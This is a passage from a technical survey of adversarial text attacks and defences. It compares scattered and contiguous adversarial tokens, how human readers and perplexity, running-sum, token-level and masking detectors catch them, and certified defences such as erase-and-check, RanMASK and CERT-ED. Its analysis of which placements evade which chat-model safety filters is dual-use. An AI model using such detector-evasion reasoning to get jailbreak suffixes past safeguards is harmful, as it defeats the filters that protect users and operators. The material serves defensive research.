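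Chance differences between reviews also need attention. Behera and colleagues provide a good model for this. They keep all ten versions of a question together and repeatedly draw new samples of questions from the original set, which shows how much the results would vary with different questions. The tester can do the same with all the conditions and placements for each review. Suppose that there are 500 reviews with one placement each, and that the contiguous and scattered attacks give different outcomes on 20 percent of them. The standard error of the difference in success rates is then about

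√(0.20 ÷ 500) ≈ 2 percentage points,

so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Adding placements reduces the part of this error that comes from the choice of positions, but only adding reviews reduces the part that comes from the choice of reviews.

Two more experiments would make the results easier to interpret. The first is a control that inserts neutral filler tokens at the same positions without optimising them. If scattered filler fools the model more often than a block of filler, some of the effect comes from interrupting the original sentences. The second would repeat the test with a larger search budget. If scattered attacks then succeed as often as block attacks, the original search was too limited. If they still succeed less often, the random positions themselves are probably weaker.

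If nearly every attack succeeds, as in AdvCodec's white-box tests on BERT, the tester should lower both token counts, perhaps to two and four, until enough attacks fail for a difference between the conditions to show.

The four conditions measure random placement. To test stronger attackers, the tester can let one attacker choose the best gap for a block and another choose any set of gaps, giving each the same total number of queries. The second attacker can always use a block, so if it succeeded less often than the first, that would show its search had failed to use the extra freedom. This comparison also does not measure whether readers or filters would notice the edits.

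## Checking whether readers and filters notice the edits

An edited text can fool a model and still fail as an attack if a reader or an automatic filter notices something wrong. A tester should check separately whether the text keeps its meaning, whether it reads naturally, and whether it looks tampered with. In the soup review, the answers can differ from one edit to the next.

| Edit | Same meaning? | Reads naturally? | Looks tampered with? |
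|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was *hot*" | No | Yes | No |
| "The soup *were* cold" | Yes | No | Probably not, since people make this mistake |
| "the waiter *Sunday* ignored us" | Yes | No | Yes |

The similarity limits described earlier check only whether an edit preserves meaning. How much it matters that an edit looks suspicious depends on who will read the text. A fake review has to get past a classifier and then convince customers. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that people do not check the inputs to chat models, so an attacker gains little by hiding edits from human readers. For chat models, the tester needs to know what an automatic filter would catch.

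### How often readers suspect an altered text

The largest study of readers is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). Its 378 adult participants read film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some of them altered by one of nine word-level attacks. They labelled each review as positive or negative, rated its clarity from 1 to 4, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They never saw the original and altered versions of the same review together in this part of the study. The table shows four of the attacks. FGA is a faster version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

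| Text | Readers gave the original label | Average clarity | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 3.44 | 21.4% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 3.06 | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.72 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.26 | 65.5% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 2.88 | 55.9% |

Across the nine attacks, participants suspected 60.3 percent of the altered texts. CLARE's texts were clearer and less suspicious than average, but participants gave them the original label only slightly more often than chance. TextFooler's texts mostly kept their label but still looked altered, a difference that a single "human evaluation" score would hide.

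When participants suspected a text, they picked out 45.3 percent of the changed words. In another task, the researchers told participants how many words had changed and asked them to choose that many, and the participants found 52.4 percent. But the attacks had changed roughly a quarter of the words in those texts, so participants choosing at random would have found about a quarter of the changed words.

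The more words an attack had changed, the more suspicious readers became and the less clear they found the text. The number of changes had no measurable effect on the label they chose or on the share of changed words they found. These results are compatible, because a reader needs to notice only one odd word to suspect the whole text. If a reader had an independent 20 percent chance of noticing each change, the chance of noticing at least one would be 67 percent with five changes and 89 percent with ten.

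Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many different amounts of change, up to 40 percent of the words, so attacks with a tighter budget would probably arouse less suspicion than the study's average suggests. The comparison between attacks is also not quite fair, because FGA could change at most 20 percent of the words and most of the others could change up to 40 percent.

Their conclusion about grammar is doubtful. They report that readers were less likely to suspect texts in which they saw grammar errors. But they had asked readers whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. Readers suspected 44.6 percent of the altered texts for which they answered "yes" and 73.0 percent of those for which they answered "no". If the researchers read these answers backwards, readers were in fact more likely to suspect texts in which they saw errors. This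 would also explain why readers seemed to report fewer errors as attacks changed more words, while a grammar checker found more.

### Grading suspicion on a scale

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale. A score of 1 meant the rater was very confident that a person had written the text and no computer had altered it, and 5 meant the rater was very confident that a computer had altered it. They used 603 sentences from film reviews and four altered versions of each, for a total of 3,015 texts. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the texts one at a time. Three workers rated each of 315 texts, and one worker rated each of the others.

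The table also shows how far the words of the altered texts overlapped with those of the originals, where 1 means complete overlap.

| Text | Average suspicion | Scored 4 or 5 | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.05 | 17% | 1 |
| Attack by Alzantot and colleagues | 2.23 | 21% | 0.88 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 0.92 |
| Typos | 2.55 | 30% | 0.94 |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 0.93 |

The altered texts averaged 2.42, still on the human side of the scale. Texts from the two lowest-scoring attacks were not quite distinguishable from the originals in a statistical test. The raters often disagreed, and all three gave the same score to only 43 of the 315 texts they all rated.

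Tonni and colleagues didn't vary the number of edits separately, but word overlap is a rough substitute because it falls as an attack changes more words. Its correlation with suspicion was only −0.06, which would explain less than half a percent of the variation in scores. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues changed the most words but aroused the least suspicion. In these texts, the choice of words seems to have mattered more than the number changed.

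This need not contradict the earlier study. Dyrmishi and colleagues used examples with widely varying amounts of change, which makes any effect of the number of edits easier to see. Tonni and colleagues used whatever examples the attacks produced and grouped typos and synonyms together, so differences between the attacks could hide an effect within each one.

The two studies differ more sharply on how visible the attacks are. In the later study, if a score of 4 or 5 counts as suspicion, raters suspected 27 percent of altered texts and 17 percent of originals. If any score above 1 counts, they suspected 71 percent of altered texts and 61 percent of originals. The 71 percent looks closer to the earlier study's 60.3 percent, but a detection rate means little without the rate at which readers suspect unaltered text. The gap between the two rates is 10 percentage points under either threshold,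 compared with 39 in the earlier study.

Warning readers about edits doesn't necessarily help them tell altered texts from originals. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues truthfully told raters that most of the sentences were altered. Average suspicion rose from 2.05 to 2.42 for the originals but only from 2.42 to 2.64 for the altered texts, so the gap narrowed.

Neither study included whole-sentence attacks or compared scattered edits with contiguous ones. Participants in AdvCodec's human test compared sentence-level with word-level text, but they were asked about language quality, not suspicion. The closest evidence on placement comes from *Breaking the Reviewer*, where readers were told that a research paper had been attacked and had to find the altered paragraph. They often sensed that something was wrong but struggled to find it, especially when small edits were spread thinly through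 a long paper. Testing the same edits in one paragraph would show how much of the difficulty came from spreading them out.

### Perplexity over a whole text and over a window

An automatic filter can look for surprising text without seeing the original. A language model gives each token a loss, which is high when the token is unlikely given the text before it:

lossᵢ = −ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Jain and colleagues tested two filters based on this loss. The whole-text filter averages the loss over all tokens and flags the text if the average exceeds a threshold. The windowed filter divides the text into short stretches of, for example, ten tokens and flags the text if the average in any stretch is too high. Perplexity rises with the average loss, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other.

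Suppose a text has 200 tokens. Ordinary tokens have a loss of 3, and ten adversarial tokens have a loss of 9. The whole-text average is

(190 × 3 + 10 × 9) ÷ 200 = 3.3,

wherever the ten tokens are. A window gives different results depending on whether they form a block or sit 20 tokens apart.

| Highest average loss | No adversarial tokens | Ten in a block | Ten scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
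| 20-token window | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 10-token window | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Single token | 3.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The figure of 9.0 for the ten-token window applies when the window lines up with the block. A filter that moves its window one token at a time will always reach this position. If the filter instead cuts the text into fixed stretches, the block may be split evenly between two of them, and each will then average 6.0.

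Scattered edits are harder to catch than the single-token row suggests, because real losses vary much more than the ones used there. A rare name or an unexpected adjective can easily have a loss of 9. If ordinary losses were independent and had a standard deviation of 3, the averages of ten-token windows would have a standard deviation of about 0.95, and the highest of 20 ordinary windows would typically reach about 4.8. A window full of adversarial tokens would still stand out, but a window with only one, averaging 3.6, would not.

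Each adversarial token raises the whole-text average by 6 ÷ 200 = 0.03, so 20 tokens would raise it to 3.6. In a text of 1,000 tokens, ten adversarial tokens would raise it only to 3.06. A fixed number of edits is therefore harder for this filter to detect in a longer document.

The example ignores the fact that an odd word also makes the words after it more surprising. In "We waited an hour lovely for the bill", "lovely" is unexpected, and so is the "for" that follows. Suppose each adversarial token followed by ordinary text adds 2 to the loss of each of the next two tokens. Ten scattered tokens then add 40 in total, while a block of ten adds only 4, because only its last token is followed by ordinary text. The whole-text average becomes 3.5 for the scattered edits and 3.32 for the block, and the average in a ten-token window with one scattered edit can rise from 3.6 to 4.0. Scattering can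 therefore make edits easier for a whole-text filter to detect, while still making them harder for a windowed filter to detect.

A block may also have a lower loss per token, because each word in a fluent added sentence makes the next one easier to predict. The sentence may then be no more surprising than the text around it, and neither filter would have much to detect.

### Detection rates and false alarms

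Jain and colleagues tested the filters on harmful requests to chat models, each with an unreadable 20-token string added by an automatic search. They set each filter's threshold at the highest value found among harmful requests without an added string. For each of five models, the windowed filter caught every attack, and the whole-text filter missed at most 1 percent.

However, the whole-text filter wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter wrongly flagged 8.9 percent. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5 to 16.2 percent, depending on which model supplied the losses. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web links and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, which is a reason to expect such errors.

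The windowed filter was less reliable when the search also optimized for low perplexity. With a ten-token window, it caught 83 percent of 20-token strings, 68 percent of ten-token strings and 73 percent of five-token strings.

Fluent attacks can remove almost all of the perplexity signal. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined 21 texts from a spam test and a harmlessness test. The BEAST attack raised average perplexity in nine of them and maximum perplexity in only two. Perplexity varied so much from text to text that any threshold would have produced many false alarms or many misses.

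Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, set a harder test with six open-weight chat models. For each model, they collected 1,012 attacks from five methods and 1,012 ordinary prompts chosen to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks. They measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

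| Detector | AUROC across six models |
|---|---|
| Whole-text perplexity | 0.46–0.51 |
| Best windowed perplexity | 0.77–0.91 |
| Running sum | 0.82–0.91 |

The whole-text filter was no better than guessing because the researchers had matched the prompts on the quantity it measures. This doesn't mean it would fail on all ordinary traffic. Filtering by window still helped, though 20-token windows consistently did worse than shorter ones because they diluted the signal.

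The running-sum detector is a standard method for spotting a lasting change in a sequence. It tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token and updates a total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k).

Here Zₜ is the uncertainty at position t compared with its usual level, and k is an allowance, set to zero in the main tests. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Suppose each ordinary token contributes −1 to W, each adversarial token contributes +3, and the threshold is 15. A block of ten adversarial tokens triggers the alarm at the fifth token. If the ten tokens are 20 positions apart, W rises to 3 at each one and returns to zero within three tokens, so the alarm never sounds.

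The published scores for LLaMA-2-7B, one of the six models, imply that the running sum caught about 85 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on about 22 percent of ordinary prompts, while the best windowed filter caught about 83 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on about 42 percent of ordinary prompts. The thresholds behind these figures maximised F1, a score that balances missed attacks against false alarms, on a set in which half the prompts were attacks.

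Real traffic contains far fewer attacks. If 42 of every 1,000 prompts were attacks and the same rates held, the running sum would raise about 36 correct alarms and 211 false ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore suggest using it to decide which prompts a slower safety classifier should check. All their attacks added one continuous string to the end of a prompt, so they did not test how well the detector finds scattered tokens.

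### Detectors that judge each token

A detector that labels individual tokens can show a reviewer where a text looks wrong. The difficulty is to separate adversarial tokens from ordinary rare ones. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, do this by assuming that adversarial tokens usually come in unbroken runs. Their detector gives each token a label cᵢ, which is 1 for adversarial and 0 for ordinary, and chooses the labels that minimise

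Σᵢ [(1 − cᵢ) lossᵢ + cᵢ u] + λ Σᵢ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σᵢ cᵢ.

The first sum adds each token's loss under the language model if the token is labelled ordinary, or u if it is labelled adversarial, where u is the token's loss if an attacker had picked it at random from all printable tokens. The second sum adds a penalty of λ each time the label changes between neighbours, and μ adjusts how readily the detector flags a token.

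The default settings are λ = 20 and μ = −1. With 50,000 printable tokens, u is ln 50,000, or about 10.8, so flagging a token adds 10.8 − 1 = 9.8 to the objective the detector minimizes. If an adversarial token has a loss of 16, flagging it replaces that loss and reduces the objective by 6.2. Flagging a run in the middle of a text also requires two label changes, which together add 40. The detector would flag ten such tokens in a row, for a reduction of 62 before the label changes, but not a single token, for a reduction of only 6.2. The shortest run it would flag is seven tokens, or four at the end of the text, where the label changes only once.

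These settings would miss the tokens in the earlier perplexity example even if they were adjacent, because their loss of 9 is lower than the penalty for flagging them. With a lower λ, the detector would be more sensitive to single tokens but would also flag more rare words in ordinary text.

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 107 requests with unreadable strings added and 107 ordinary ones, and it classified all of them correctly. At the token level, it found 98 percent of the adversarial tokens, and 89 percent of the tokens it flagged were adversarial. Even if the ordinary requests were all different, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3 percent. The test also suited the detector's assumptions, because each string was an unbroken run of very improbable tokens.

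Another approach removes one word at a time and checks whether the remaining text becomes easier to predict. *LinkPrompt* (2024) describes such a filter, modelled on an earlier detector called ONION. It should work better on scattered edits, because deleting a lone odd word removes its high loss and also makes the next few words easier to predict. The improvement is smaller when the word comes from a block, since the other odd words remain. In the *LinkPrompt* tests, however, filtering sometimes greatly reduced the model's accuracy and made some weaker attacks more successful.

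### Masking words and checking the label

Perplexity filters ask whether a text is surprising. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, instead test whether the classifier's answer depends on a few unusual words. Their detector, GradMLMD, uses a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. It has four steps:

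1. Use the classifier's gradients to rank the words by influence, and select the top 30 percent.
2. Hide one selected word at a time and have the masked model suggest three replacements.
3. Run the classifier on each new version and count how often the label changes.
4. Divide this count by three times the number of words in the text, and flag the text if the result exceeds a threshold.

The attack on the soup review changed "ignored" to "overlooked" and "cold" to "cool", and the label flipped only after both changes. If the masked model replaces either word with one closer to the original, the label will probably flip back. For this 21-word review, the detector tests seven words with three replacements each. If all six replacements for the two altered words change the label, the score is 6 ÷ 63, or about 0.10. Ordinary texts mostly score close to zero.

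Attacks that stop as soon as the label flips are easier to detect, because the altered text is still close to the point where the label changes. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason TextFooler is relatively easy to detect. The table shows the detector's accuracy when the classifier was BERT. Each test used 500 ordinary and 500 altered texts.

| Attack | Level | News | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
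| PWWS | Word | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| TextFooler | Word | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| TextBugger | Character | 95.1% | 95.7% |
| DeepWordBug | Character | 94.0% | 93.3% |

Accuracy counts missed attacks and false alarms together. With equal numbers of ordinary and altered texts, 97.9 percent accuracy means the two error rates average 2.1 percent, so the false-alarm rate is at most 4.2 percent. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, accuracy against TextFooler was only 86.8 percent, so the error rates averaged 13.2 percent.

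The detector needs the classifier's gradients and many extra runs. A 200-word review requires 180 versions of the text, compared with 600 if every word were tested. The experiments did not test added sentences or paraphrases. An added sentence might still mislead the classifier after any one word is replaced, because the rest of the sentence would remain.

Surrounding text probably matters too. When only one word is altered, the ordinary words around it help the masked model suggest a normal replacement, but in a block of edits the adjacent words are also adversarial. Zhang and colleagues found that an older detector that hides several words at once usually did worse, even after they gave it a masked model to fill the gaps. They attribute this partly to several missing words being hard to restore together, which is consistent with blocks being harder to repair.

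### How number and placement affect each check

The effect of a larger budget, or of scattering it, depends on which check the text has to pass.

| Check | More adversarial tokens | Scattered instead of in a block |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | More suspicion in short reviews, though the choice of words can matter more | No direct comparison; thinly spread edits were hard to locate in long papers |
| Whole-text perplexity | Easier to detect if the tokens are surprising | About equally visible, or more visible because more neighbours become surprising |
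| Windowed perplexity | Easier to detect if the extra tokens share a window | Harder to detect |
| Running sum, or token labels that favour runs | Easier to detect if the extra tokens lengthen a run | Much harder to detect |
| Deleting or masking one word at a time | No clear general effect | Probably easier to detect |

Most of the right-hand column follows from how the detectors calculate their scores. A tester could check it by running every detector on the texts from the four-condition placement experiment, with each threshold set to give the same false-alarm rate, perhaps 1 percent, on ordinary documents of the same kind and length. Comparing the results with those for unedited texts and the experiment's neutral-filler control would show whether a detector responds to the attack or to any interruption.

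Human raters could judge the same texts, with each rater seeing only one version of each document. The tester should ask about meaning, naturalness and suspicion separately, and report how often raters suspected the unedited texts.

Since scattering hides edits from some detectors and may expose them to others, a defender might combine two kinds of detector. However, two detectors that each flag 5 percent of ordinary texts could together flag as many as 10 percent, so the tester should set the threshold based on the pair's combined false-alarm rate.

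## Guaranteeing robustness within a budget

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated budget can change a model's result on a given text, however good the search. If B(x) contains every text that the attacker could make from x, the certificate states that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x).

The guarantee covers only texts in B(x), so the definition of B(x) must specify the unit of editing, the largest number of edits, the permitted operations (inserting, deleting or replacing) and any restriction on where the edits may go. A certificate for five replaced words doesn't cover a text with one inserted word. The definition must also match what attackers can do. SAFER, a certificate from 2020, covers only replacements from a list of synonyms. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text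 Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that a defender can't know which synonyms an attacker will use.

Many certificates cover every combination of edits up to a given number, regardless of meaning or fluency, so they also cover the smaller set that a reader would accept. They guarantee that the model's prediction stays the same, which doesn't help if the original prediction was wrong.

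### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed a certificate for filters that block harmful requests to chat models. Their attacker takes a request that the filter would block and adds tokens until the filter lets it through. The defence, called erase-and-check, has four steps:

1. Choose d, the largest number of added tokens to guard against.
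2. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
3. Delete a set of up to d tokens that the attacker could have added, and run the filter on the remainder. Repeat this for every such set.
4. Flag the prompt if the filter flags the full prompt or any remainder.

To prove this, let P be a harmful request that the filter flags, and let P′ be the same request after an attacker has added at most d tokens. One of the sets in step 3 consists of exactly the added tokens. Deleting that set leaves P, which the filter flags, so the procedure flags P′. The defender does not need to know which tokens the attacker added or how the attacker chose them.

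The number of sets depends on where the additions may go. Kumar and colleagues define three threat models, each including the one before it. The table lists the number of deletions for a received prompt of 40 tokens when d is 6.

| Threat model | Where the added tokens may be | Deletions to check |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Together at the end | 6 |
| Insertion | In one block anywhere | 225 |
| Infusion | Anywhere, together or scattered | 4,598,478 |

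For a suffix, the procedure deletes the last token, the last two, and so on up to six. A block of one token can be in 40 places, a block of two in 39, and a block of six in 35, which makes 225 in total. For scattered tokens, the procedure has to try every set of one to six tokens:

C(40, 1) + C(40, 2) + … + C(40, 6) = 4,598,478,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

The number of separate places where an attacker can add text matters more here than the number of tokens added. Kumar and colleagues also extend the method to several blocks. Guarding against two blocks of up to six tokens each would take at most 25,200 pairs of deletions, far fewer than for six scattered tokens, even though the attacker could add twice as much text.

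### Measured cost

Kumar and colleagues timed the procedure on safe prompts, which it can clear only after running every check. For the filter, they trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to separate safe prompts from harmful ones. Guarding against one block of up to 30 tokens took an average of 0.30 seconds per prompt. Guarding against scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

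The prompts in this test averaged about 14 tokens, with a maximum of 30. A 14-token prompt has 6,475 sets of up to six tokens. The 40-token prompt in the table has about 700 times as many, so it would take far longer than 28 seconds. The short prompts probably also explain why the time for a block barely increased when the limit rose from 10 tokens (0.28 seconds) to 30, since most of them had no blocks of more than 20 tokens to delete.

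AdvCodec had already scattered tokens through reviews to fool classifiers when Kumar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no existing attack in the infusion mode. SlotGCG has since spread tokens through prompts to chat models. A guarantee that covers only one block therefore leaves out attacks that researchers have built.

### What the certified detection rates measure

The certified detection rate was 100 percent with DistilBERT and 92 percent with Llama 2, a chat model that Kumar and colleagues instructed to judge whether a prompt was harmful. These figures are the filters' own accuracy on harmful prompts that nobody had attacked. By the argument above,

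detection by erase-and-check after the attack ≥ detection by the filter before the attack.

The certified rate is therefore the same for all three threat models and for any d, though a larger d takes more time and risks more false alarms. The DistilBERT figure comes from 120 prompts, so the true rate could be a few points lower. Without the erasing step, the same filter missed every harmful prompt once a gradient-based attack had added 12 tokens.

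The certified rate means little without the number of false alarms, which the guarantee doesn't cover, because a filter that flagged every prompt would have a certified rate of 100 percent. Deleting words can make a harmless question look harmful, as when "How do I avoid poisoning my dog?" loses "avoid". Each extra remainder also gives the filter another chance to flag a safe prompt. If it wrongly flagged each version of a safe prompt with an independent probability of 0.1 percent, the 226 checks for one block in a 40-token prompt would produce a false alarm 20 percent of the time.

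DistilBERT did much better because its training included safe prompts with tokens missing. Out of 120 safe prompts, it cleared 98.3 percent (two errors) when the procedure deleted blocks of up to 30 tokens, and 99.2 percent (one error) when the procedure deleted up to six scattered tokens. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy on safe prompts fell faster with blocks than with suffixes.

The guarantee covers only insertions. If the attacker replaces a word of the request, the procedure can delete the new word but can't restore the old one, and the filter may not flag the request with that word missing. A paraphrased request is in effect a new request, so the guarantee applies only if the filter would flag the paraphrase itself.

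### Cheaper versions that give up the guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also built three faster versions and tested them on suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

| Version | Deletions it tries | Harmful prompts detected | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC | A random 30 percent of the full list | Over 90% | Under 0.03 seconds |
| GreedyEC | One token at a time, choosing the deletion that most raises the filter's harmful score, for nine rounds | Over 94% | Under 0.06 seconds |
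| GradEC | Deletions from a mask optimised over 100 rounds | 76% | Under 0.4 seconds |

GradEC uses a mask much as an attacker does, but for the opposite purpose. It multiplies each token's embedding ωᵢ by a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and adjusts these numbers to minimise

Loss(filter(m₁ω₁, …, mₙωₙ), harmful).

At each round it sets every mᵢ to 0 or 1, removes the tokens with a zero and runs the filter on the rest. (In AdvCodec's mask, a zero protects the token instead.)

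None of the three versions is certain to try the one deletion that recovers the original request. RandEC did well when it tried only 30 percent of the deletions, presumably because the filter often flags a request once most of the suffix is gone. The attack in these tests targeted only the filter, so an attacker who knew about the erasing step might do better.

### Voting over randomly masked copies

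Erase-and-check can flag a prompt on the basis of a single flagged remainder because it guarantees against only one kind of error. Most classifiers have to guard against errors in both directions. An attacker may want to make a good review look bad or a bad one look good, and a rule that favoured either label would help one of these attackers. Certificates for classifiers therefore tend to rely on a majority vote.

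This requirement is expensive. Kumar and colleagues worked out what a majority rule could certify if it used the same shortened prompts as their suffix defence. If the filter flags s of the versions of a harmful prompt, the guarantee can't extend beyond

min(s − 1, ⌊d ÷ 2⌋)

added tokens. With d = 20 and five flagged versions, the limit is four tokens, whereas erase-and-check covers all 20.

RanMASK, a method by Zeng and colleagues, hides a random subset of the words in each of many copies of a text. It classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The classifier is trained on masked texts so that it can handle the missing words. If an attacker has changed only a few words, many copies will have all of those words hidden.

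Suppose the text has h words, the attacker has replaced m of them, and k words stay visible in each copy. There are C(h, k) equally likely choices of visible words, and C(h − m, k) of them avoid every edited word. The chance that the mask hides all m edits is therefore

H = C(h − m, k) ÷ C(h, k).

In the attacked soup review, two of the 21 words have changed. If six randomly chosen words stay visible, the chance of hiding one edit is 15/21, and the chance of then hiding the other is 14/20, so the chance of hiding both is one half. This chance is the same whether the edits are adjacent or far apart, because every set of six visible positions is equally likely. A mask that covered one unbroken stretch of words would be more likely to hide a block of edits than scattered ones.

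When the mask hides every edit, the copy is identical to a masked copy of the original text, and the classifier gives it the same label. Let p be the share of votes for the predicted label on the original. In the worst case, every copy that shows an edit changes its vote, so the label keeps at least p − (1 − H) of the votes. It is certain to win if

p − (1 − H) > 0.5.

For one edit in the soup review, H is about 71 percent, so the label needs more than 79 percent of the votes to be certified. For two edits it would need more than 100 percent, so no certificate is possible. In a longer text, a certificate can cover more edits. With 20 visible words in a 200-word review and five edits, H is 59 percent, and a label with more than 91 percent of the votes is safe.

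Running every possible mask would take too long, so the defender samples a few thousand and calculates a lower bound on p. The guarantee then holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95 percent.

### How many words RanMASK certifies

Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of the AG News items against any change of five words, and more than half of a set of film-review sentences against any change of two. *MaskPure* (2024), which presents a related defence that fills the gaps with predicted words, gives RanMASK's results on AG News at several masking rates. The last column below applies the formula for H to a 40-word text, about the average length of an AG News item.

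| Words masked | Accuracy | Reported certified size | Chance of hiding that many edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 40% |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 35% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 48% |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 50% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 57% |

The sizes in the first four rows can't be valid guarantees, because the copies that hide every edit have to form a majority by themselves, and in those rows they don't, whatever the length of the text. The 80 percent row would need an almost unanimous vote. One possible explanation is that the software counted the first edit that broke the guarantee. The result at 90 percent is possible if the label has about 93 percent of the votes.

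Zeng and colleagues also reduce the worst-case loss, 1 − H, by multiplying it by a factor β. Among the copies that show an edited position, β is the share that voted for the predicted label on the original text. The other copies can't take votes away from that label because they hadn't voted for it. But β depends on which positions the attacker edits, which the defender doesn't know. *MaskPure* follows RanMASK in replacing β with p, the average over all masks. An attacker could choose positions where β is higher than p, so a strict guarantee has to use a value that holds for every choice, such as β = 1.

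### Random deletion and mixed edits

RanMASK compares texts position by position, so its certificate doesn't hold when a word is inserted. The insertion makes the text one position longer, so none of its masked copies can match a masked copy of the original. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) solves this by deleting words instead of masking them. It deletes each word independently with probability q. If the inserted word is deleted, the original text could have produced the same copy.

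All m edited words disappear with probability qᵐ, which again depends only on their number. Let μ₁ be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's share. With m replacements, the attacker can lower the first and raise the second by at most 1 − qᵐ each, so the label is safe if

μ₁ − μ₂ > 2(1 − qᵐ).

Solving for m gives a certified size of

r = ⌊log_q((2 + μ₂ − μ₁) ÷ 2)⌋.

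Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee is the same size for any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements, so it applies to edit distance. With q = 0.9 and bounds of 95 and 5 percent, it covers five edits. Even with a unanimous vote, it would cover only six, because seven edits would all disappear in 48 percent of copies, which is less than half.

If the attacker can only insert words, the same votes give a much larger guarantee, covering 21 insertions. When the received text contains 21 added words, about 11 percent of its randomly thinned copies contain none of them, and these are also randomly thinned copies of the original. Votes against the winning label came from at most 5 percent of all copies, which is less than half of that 11 percent, so the label also has a majority on the original text.

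Huang and colleagues compared RanMASK and CERT-ED on five datasets, using RoBERTa as the classifier. The certified size is the median over the test texts, measured in replaced words for RanMASK and in edits of any kind for CERT-ED.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy, no defence | RanMASK accuracy | RanMASK size | CERT-ED accuracy | CERT-ED size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9% | 2 | 93.3% | 2 |
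| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam filter | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1% | 7 | 92.1% | 8 |

A certificate of the same size is stronger for CERT-ED, because six edits of any kind can produce many more texts than six replacements can. But both methods certify small budgets. Two words are 5 percent of an average news item but less than 1 percent of an average film review, and eight words are 2 percent of an average SatNews article. Many of the attacks described earlier change between 5 and 20 percent of a text. The sentences AdvCodec added to reviews averaged 19 tokens, more than any size in the table, though a certificate for insertions alone could cover a sentence of that length.

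The six edits on the spam and LUN datasets are the most that CERT-ED can certify with 90 percent deletion. A higher deletion rate raises this limit but leaves fewer words for the classifier to use. At 90 percent, a 38-word news item keeps about four words and a 385-word article about 38. The best results came from deleting 80 percent of the words in AG News and 95 percent in SatNews. *AdaptDel* (2025), a later method, adapts the deletion rate instead of fixing it in advance.

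A larger certificate isn't always desirable. Huang and colleagues note that the sentiment of a text may depend on a single adjective. A classifier certified against any two edits must keep its answer when someone replaces "terrible" with "wonderful", even if that word decides the true label. For such tasks, a large certificate may partly measure overstability, the weakness that Jia and Liang exposed by adding sentences. Spam and fake-news detection usually draw on evidence from the whole text, so these guarantees suit them better.

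### Defences judged by experiment

Random masking and deletion can also help against attacks that exceed the certified size, but without a guarantee. Huang and colleagues attacked 1,000 AG News items with TextFooler. Accuracy after the attack was 22.1 percent with no defence, 48.5 percent with RanMASK and 56.1 percent with CERT-ED. On SatNews, the CLARE attack didn't lower the accuracy of either defence, but every attempt against them timed out after ten minutes, and Huang and colleagues counted timeouts as failed attacks.

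*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports that a random-masking model resisted attacks best when it used a single masked copy of the input, and became more vulnerable as it averaged over more copies. The paper concludes that much of the apparent robustness came from obscuring the attack. Unlike a certificate, this kind of robustness depends on misleading the attacker. Random changes in the model's scores can make it harder to compare one edit with another, and averaging removes that noise.

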